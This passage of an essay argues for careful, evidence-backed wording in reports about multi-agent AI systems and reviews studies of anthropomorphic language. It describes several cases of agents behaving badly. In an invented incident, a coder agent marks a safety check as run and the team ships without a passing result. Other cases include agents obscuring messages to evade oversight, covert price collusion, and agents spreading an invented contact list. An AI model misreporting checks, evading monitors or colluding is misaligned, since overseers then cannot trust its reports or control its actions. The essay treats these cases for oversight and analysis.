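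The statement that a team of agents wants to finish its work by Friday could be a pattern claim, which describes what the team has done. For example, the team may have finished by Friday in nine of the last ten weeks. The evidence is a count that includes the weeks it missed, because a few memorable Fridays prove very little. A pattern claim doesn't explain the pattern, which might come from a script that releases whatever exists at five o'clock every Friday. The engineer should drop the claim if a fuller count doesn't support it or the pattern stops.

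A prediction claim is the stronger claim that treating the team as having a goal predicts what it will do when circumstances change. The engineer can test this with the changed-conditions test she used on the security check. She might write down that the team will drop its optional tasks and still release on Friday, then add two days of work on Wednesday. If the release slips to Monday, or if "a script runs every Friday" predicts the results just as well, she should go back to the pattern claim. She should also say which changes she tried.

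Finally, an inner claim is a claim that something inside the system represents the Friday deadline and helps produce the behaviour. This is the hardest of the four to support. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers inside a model as it processes the sentence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain why a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a belief. One early probe was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones, so it had presumably picked up something other than truth. Later probes did better, but even a good one might be tracking what experts widely believe, since that usually matches the truth in the training examples.

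Believing something also differs from accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence, while what people accept also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can tell the two apart, and think researchers need to watch what a system does in many settings. Suppose a probe suggests that the reviewer believes some code is safe. The engineer could show it the same code and test results twice, once for a toy website and once for a hospital. If the probe finds signs of belief for the website but not for the hospital, it would be more accurate to say that the reviewer was willing to assume the code was safe.

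Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it, as Freire and colleagues point out. They describe a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model's behaviour changed. A claim about a model's internal state needs this kind of evidence. Someone who makes such a claim should withdraw it if altering the state makes no difference, or if the state appears only in examples like those used to find it. For a claim about a team, they would also have to show how a state in one agent affects what the whole group does.

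One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a plan file can exist without affecting anything, and a team can reliably finish by Friday without having one. None of them establishes whether the team has beliefs in the sense philosophers argue about. On Shevlin's graded view, that question may not have a yes-or-no answer. I think component and pattern claims are enough for most reports.

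### A note on page 10

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem at length in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, because they needed many verbs to describe the dozens of ways in which groups of agents can fail. They work at Gradient Institute and wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026.

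A note near the front of the report explains how it uses some of these words. When the report mentions agents "planning", "negotiating" or "colluding", each term "describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects". An agent plans if it produces outputs that we would associate with planning in a human. The report says these terms don't imply that agents have human-like understanding, intent or moral agency.

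The report's note on belief and goal words gets a good deal right. It explains that the words describe patterns, so people who disagree about whether machines think can still use the report. It also sensibly includes effects, since customers pay more when sellers' agents keep prices high, whatever is going on inside the agents. The main text often follows the note. For example, it defines "false consensus" as agents coming to agree on and reinforce an incorrect conclusion, and traces this to shared models and a tendency to go along with others, both of which an engineer can check for.

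A definition of planning that requires only human-like output is easy to meet. An agent that prints a numbered list and then ignores it would qualify, because we associate such lists with planning. We expect a person's plan to affect what she does next, and the definition would be better if it required that of agents too.

The rest of the report may not be consistent with the note. In the glossary, which begins on page 105, "agency" includes the ability to "form intentions", and "coordinated deception" includes populations of agents that defeat oversight "intentionally". Another passage mentions counterparties with "hidden intent". The note may rule out only human-like intent and leave room for a thinner kind, but the report never specifies what behaviour would count as the thinner kind.

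Goal words need particular care when explaining why agents' messages have become unreadable. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents whose messages drift into an unreadable shorthand because it is efficient from agents that make their messages unreadable to escape oversight. The messages could look the same, so an overseer needs other evidence of intent. Reid and colleagues describe a suitable test, which they call a honeypot evaluation. Testers tell an agent either that somebody is monitoring it or that nobody is, and keep everything else the same. If messages become unreadable only when the agents are told they are being monitored, "to avoid oversight" is a prediction claim with some support. If they are equally unreadable either way, efficiency is a better guess.

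Some mental words outside the note's list are well chosen. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent to look up the list. That agent created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Reid and colleagues write that the shared file system "carried that belief from agent to agent". "Belief" is useful here because, unlike "the agents read a file name", it leads us to expect that the agents will keep searching, probably in new places.

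A definition at the front helps, but it isn't enough for a hundred-page report. The report recommends reading it in sequence, but people look things up in reports of this length, and someone who turns straight to "coordinated deception" in the glossary won't see the definition at the front. The glossary entry could have included the test.

### Eight words

An engineer can do the same for the words she uses most. When she doesn't have the evidence, she can use the plainer phrases in the last column, which are usually only a few words longer.

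| Word | What it invites people to infer | Unit to name | Evidence that earns it | Plainer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decides | Something weighed alternatives and could have chosen another | The instance or script whose output settled the matter | Relevant changes to its input change the outcome | "The script released version 14 after the reviewer output 'approve'" |
| agrees | Several parties formed separate views | Each instance, with what it had read | Answers saved before the instances read each other's | "Three copies of one model each output 'approve'" |
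| debates | Exchanging arguments improved the answer | The instances that exchanged messages | A better score than a vote with the same computation | "They revised their answers after reading each other's" |
| reviews | Something compared the work with the right standard and could have stopped it | The instance, the version and the standard | It finds planted faults, and its objection blocks the release | "It compared version 14 with the task list" |
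| knows | The information will affect every action it bears on | The instance or file that holds the information | Removing the information changes what the unit does | "The rule was in the planner's context" |
| wants | It will look for another route if somebody blocks this one | The smallest unit that shows the behaviour | Correct predictions under changed conditions | "18 of its last 20 changes were under 200 lines" |
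| colludes | Sellers are coordinating at customers' expense | The sellers' agents and the channel between them | Messages about prices, or high prices that sellers defend by punishing undercutting | "Their prices matched and stayed 60 per cent above cost" |
| team | Members share information and a purpose | The instances, the scripts and the channels | A record that every member reads, and work that depends on it | "Three instances of one model and a merge script" |

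Naming the right unit probably prevents more mistakes than anything else in the table. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI Terms Create Gaps in Accountability* notes that some legislation describes tools as "making" consequential decisions, and warns that human-like language in policy can obscure who is responsible. A lawmaker who had to name the unit would have to ask who set the rule that the tool applied.

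The same word can also need different evidence in different cases. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that collude by discussing prices openly, by watching each other's prices, or by hiding signals in ordinary messages. A transcript may be enough to show open collusion, but it won't help much with agents that only watch each other's prices.

### One incident, three reports

Suppose the company now requires a safety check before any change to the login code goes live. The check tests whether one customer could use another customer's reset link. One afternoon the planner, coder and reviewer release a change without a passing result. (The details are invented.) The engineer could write the incident up in mental words:

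> The team knew the safety check was required, but it wanted to get the change out that afternoon. When the check held things up, the coder decided to move on and told the reviewer it had taken care of the check. The reviewer trusted the coder and agreed to release.

An overseer who reads this will probably think she has a dishonest coder and a gullible reviewer. She might replace the coder's model, add "never skip the safety check" to its prompt and start a second reviewer. She would also watch for another attempt, which is a good idea. But the report doesn't include what the first reviewer could see, so the second will read the same files.

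Here is the same incident in purely mechanical words:

> At 14:02 process 2 called the link test. The call ended after 600 seconds and returned no value. Process 2 appended "link test run" to the status file. At 14:20 process 3 output "approve". At 14:21 the merge script released version 31.

Every sentence in the report is true, and none implies a motive. The overseer will most likely restart the test server, give the check more time to finish and close the case. She could learn more by reading the log herself, but the report gives her no reason to expect the next missing result to end the same way.

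A calibrated version takes longer:

> Version 31 went live without a passing safety check. The check ended with no result because the test server stopped responding. The coder then wrote "link test run" in the shared file. The reviewer output "approve" with that note and the task list in its context, but not the check's log. Our merge script looks only for that word. In the previous month, the check ended with no result six times, and the team released the code five of those times. The check failed four times, and each time the coder fixed the code and ran the check again. The team therefore tends to treat a missing result as a pass. We have not tested whether it is trying to avoid the check. Until the script requires a recorded pass, an engineer will approve each release.

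The overseer now has a claim about a pattern, supported by numbers, and a clear statement that nobody has tested the stronger claim. The four failures are also useful evidence, because a team that simply wanted to escape the check would have had a reason to release after those too. But the failures don't rule out a team that ignores the check only when nobody is likely to notice.

She would first change the script so that it releases a version only if the check has recorded a pass for that version. Next, she could replace the coder's note with what Reid and colleagues call a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields that software can check. In their example, a booking agent stops and asks if the departure airport field is empty, whereas it could have guessed if given a plain-text request. Here, the coder would have to enter "pass", "fail" or "no result" in a field for the result.

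Then she could make the check return nothing on a copy of the team that can't reach the live website. If the copy waits for a result, the handoff was probably the problem. If the coder starts entering "pass" for checks that returned nothing, or runs a shortened check and reports that instead, she has some reason to say that the team is trying to get round the check. She can monitor the team more closely before she has the answer, because that requires much less evidence than accusing it.

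The calibrated report identifies a human choice, that somebody at the company wrote a script that looks for a single word, even though it may seem to blame no one. It doesn't single out one agent, because the coder's note, the reviewer's approval and the script all contributed. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures have no single decisive step, but readers may still look for one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that when the AI in a story consisted of a language model and an agentic component, people judged the agentic component to be more of a cause. An engineer who names only the coder may therefore draw attention away from the script.

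### Disclaimers, scare quotes and parrots

Many writers would rather keep the mental words and add a warning. The evidence that this works is mixed.

A disclaimer can leave the misleading part of a sentence intact. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) reports how people rewrote chatbots' replies to make them seem less human. One chatbot had written that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012, and someone who wanted to disclose that it was an AI changed this to "I was a young AI". Another reply began "I am an AI language model and do not have feelings or emotions", then added that it didn't mind waiting for the user to return. A participant still found this humanlike, because "waiting" suggests that the program is expecting somebody. The rewrite kept the disclaimer but said that the chatbot would respond to the next prompt. These are single examples from people who were looking for humanlike qualities.

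*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) summarises several studies of labels and disclaimers. Some found that disclaimers made users more cautious and less likely to rely too heavily on an AI system. In others, experienced users were often unaffected, and customers who learned they were talking to a chatbot did not necessarily find it less helpful. Placement may matter too. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that in January 2026 the notice that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on its screen.

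Nobody seems to have tested scare quotes in this way. I suspect they do little, because they show that a word doesn't quite fit, but not which part of its meaning is wrong. If the engineer writes that the reviewer "checked" the code, her manager can't tell whether the reviewer read the wrong file, missed an obvious fault, or did the job well but isn't conscious.

The evidence about replacing one metaphor with another is better. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three short videos based on Dennett's stances. One explained how language models work as machines, one presented them as tools for certain tasks, and one presented them as companions with intentions. The researchers then asked 470 people how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to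 feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the others. People who watched the machine or tool video did not give lower ratings than people who watched no video.

So it may be easier to talk people into seeing a mind than to talk them out of it. But in a second study, with 604 people, the machine video made them less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This result is arguably more important for an overseer, who needs to notice when the reviewer's answers are inconsistent, whatever she thinks about its inner life.

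Designers have suggested more unusual metaphors. So and colleagues discuss a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that a language model imitates, and propose loading animations that show how a model produces its answers. They did not test whether either idea changes what people infer. An animation could at least give specific information. For example, while the engineer waits for the reviewer's verdict, the merge screen could show which files the reviewer has read.

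Changing the words alone seems to affect people's views of AI much less than showing them a video that presents a model as a companion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used human-sounding language, and the other half gave the same information in plainer words. The researchers measured changes in 13 outcomes, including who people thought was responsible for harm and whether they thought humans might lose control of AI. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last.

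Another group read articles about the dangers of AI, to test whether reading could change people's views at all. They became less confident in safety testing and less positive about AI's effect on society, so the method can detect some changes. But the articles did not change how much responsibility they gave to users or developers. The finding that wording made no difference is therefore less convincing for responsibility than for safety testing. All 815 people in the final sample read about AI in general, and none had to decide what to do about a particular failure.

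Other studies suggest that wording can affect blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, wrote two versions of a story in which a program called "Dr. A.I." gave health advice that put patients in hospital. The program was the grammatical agent in one version and an instrument in the other. The average ratings did not differ between versions. In a statistical model that accounted for people's experience with AI, however, those who read the agent version held the company less responsible, and those with little experience held the AI more responsible. The study had only 122 participants, all students, and the ratings were uneven, so I would treat it as little more than a reason for care.

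The design of an incident form could also affect how investigators assign blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* describes research in which seeing an AI as having a mind led people to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties. It did not reduce the company's blame when people rated each party separately. An incident form could use separate ratings for the engineer, the company and the software.

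Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text tells people may matter more than its style. This suggests that the calibrated incident report would be useful mostly because of its facts. The mental version left out what the reviewer had read, and the mechanical version left out what happened the previous month. An engineer who added both to the mental version might get most of the benefit while keeping "knew" and "decided". This is a guess, because nobody has given the three kinds of report to overseers and counted how many fix the script.

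### Slow, stale and sneaky

Calibrated wording takes time: the engineer's calibrated report is about three times as long as either of the others, and she had to search a month of logs before she could write it. While the website is down, she should tell her colleague "the reviewer thinks it's fine" and get on with the repair. The colleague knows how the reviewer works and can ask what she means. She should take more care over text that will circulate more widely, such as an incident report, a public statement or a request to give the agents more access. Good logging reduces the searching needed later. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each instance its own identifier and recording what each agent inferred from the messages it received. That record might have shown at once that the reviewer took "run" to mean "passed".

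People may also turn calibrated wording into boilerplate. If the company requires it, somebody will write a template, and soon every report will include the phrase "decided, in a purely functional sense". The phrase will be accurate, but readers will skip it. A better rule is to require details that could be wrong, such as the version the reviewer read or the number of times something happened. If the engineer can paste a sentence into next month's report unchanged, she can probably delete it. She could also leave out the strength of a claim when it is obvious, as in "The script looks only for that word".

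The hardest objection to answer is that calibrated wording still implies a mind. The engineer wrote that the team "tends to treat a missing result as a pass", and treating one thing as another is something minds do. I think the objection is partly right. To follow the sentence, a reader has to think of the team as taking in information and acting on it, and "processes a missing result as a pass" would be no better. But the engineer supported her sentence with a count and said what she had not tested, so a sceptical colleague could try to prove her wrong by looking up the five releases, or by making the check return nothing and seeing what happens.

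Some people will still read too much into a description that uses belief or goal words. An overseer may picture a lazy team that cuts corners when it can, even with the four repaired failures in front of her. But the mechanical report can also mislead. "The call ended after 600 seconds and returned no value" sounds like a glitch, so few people will check whether the same thing has happened six times before.
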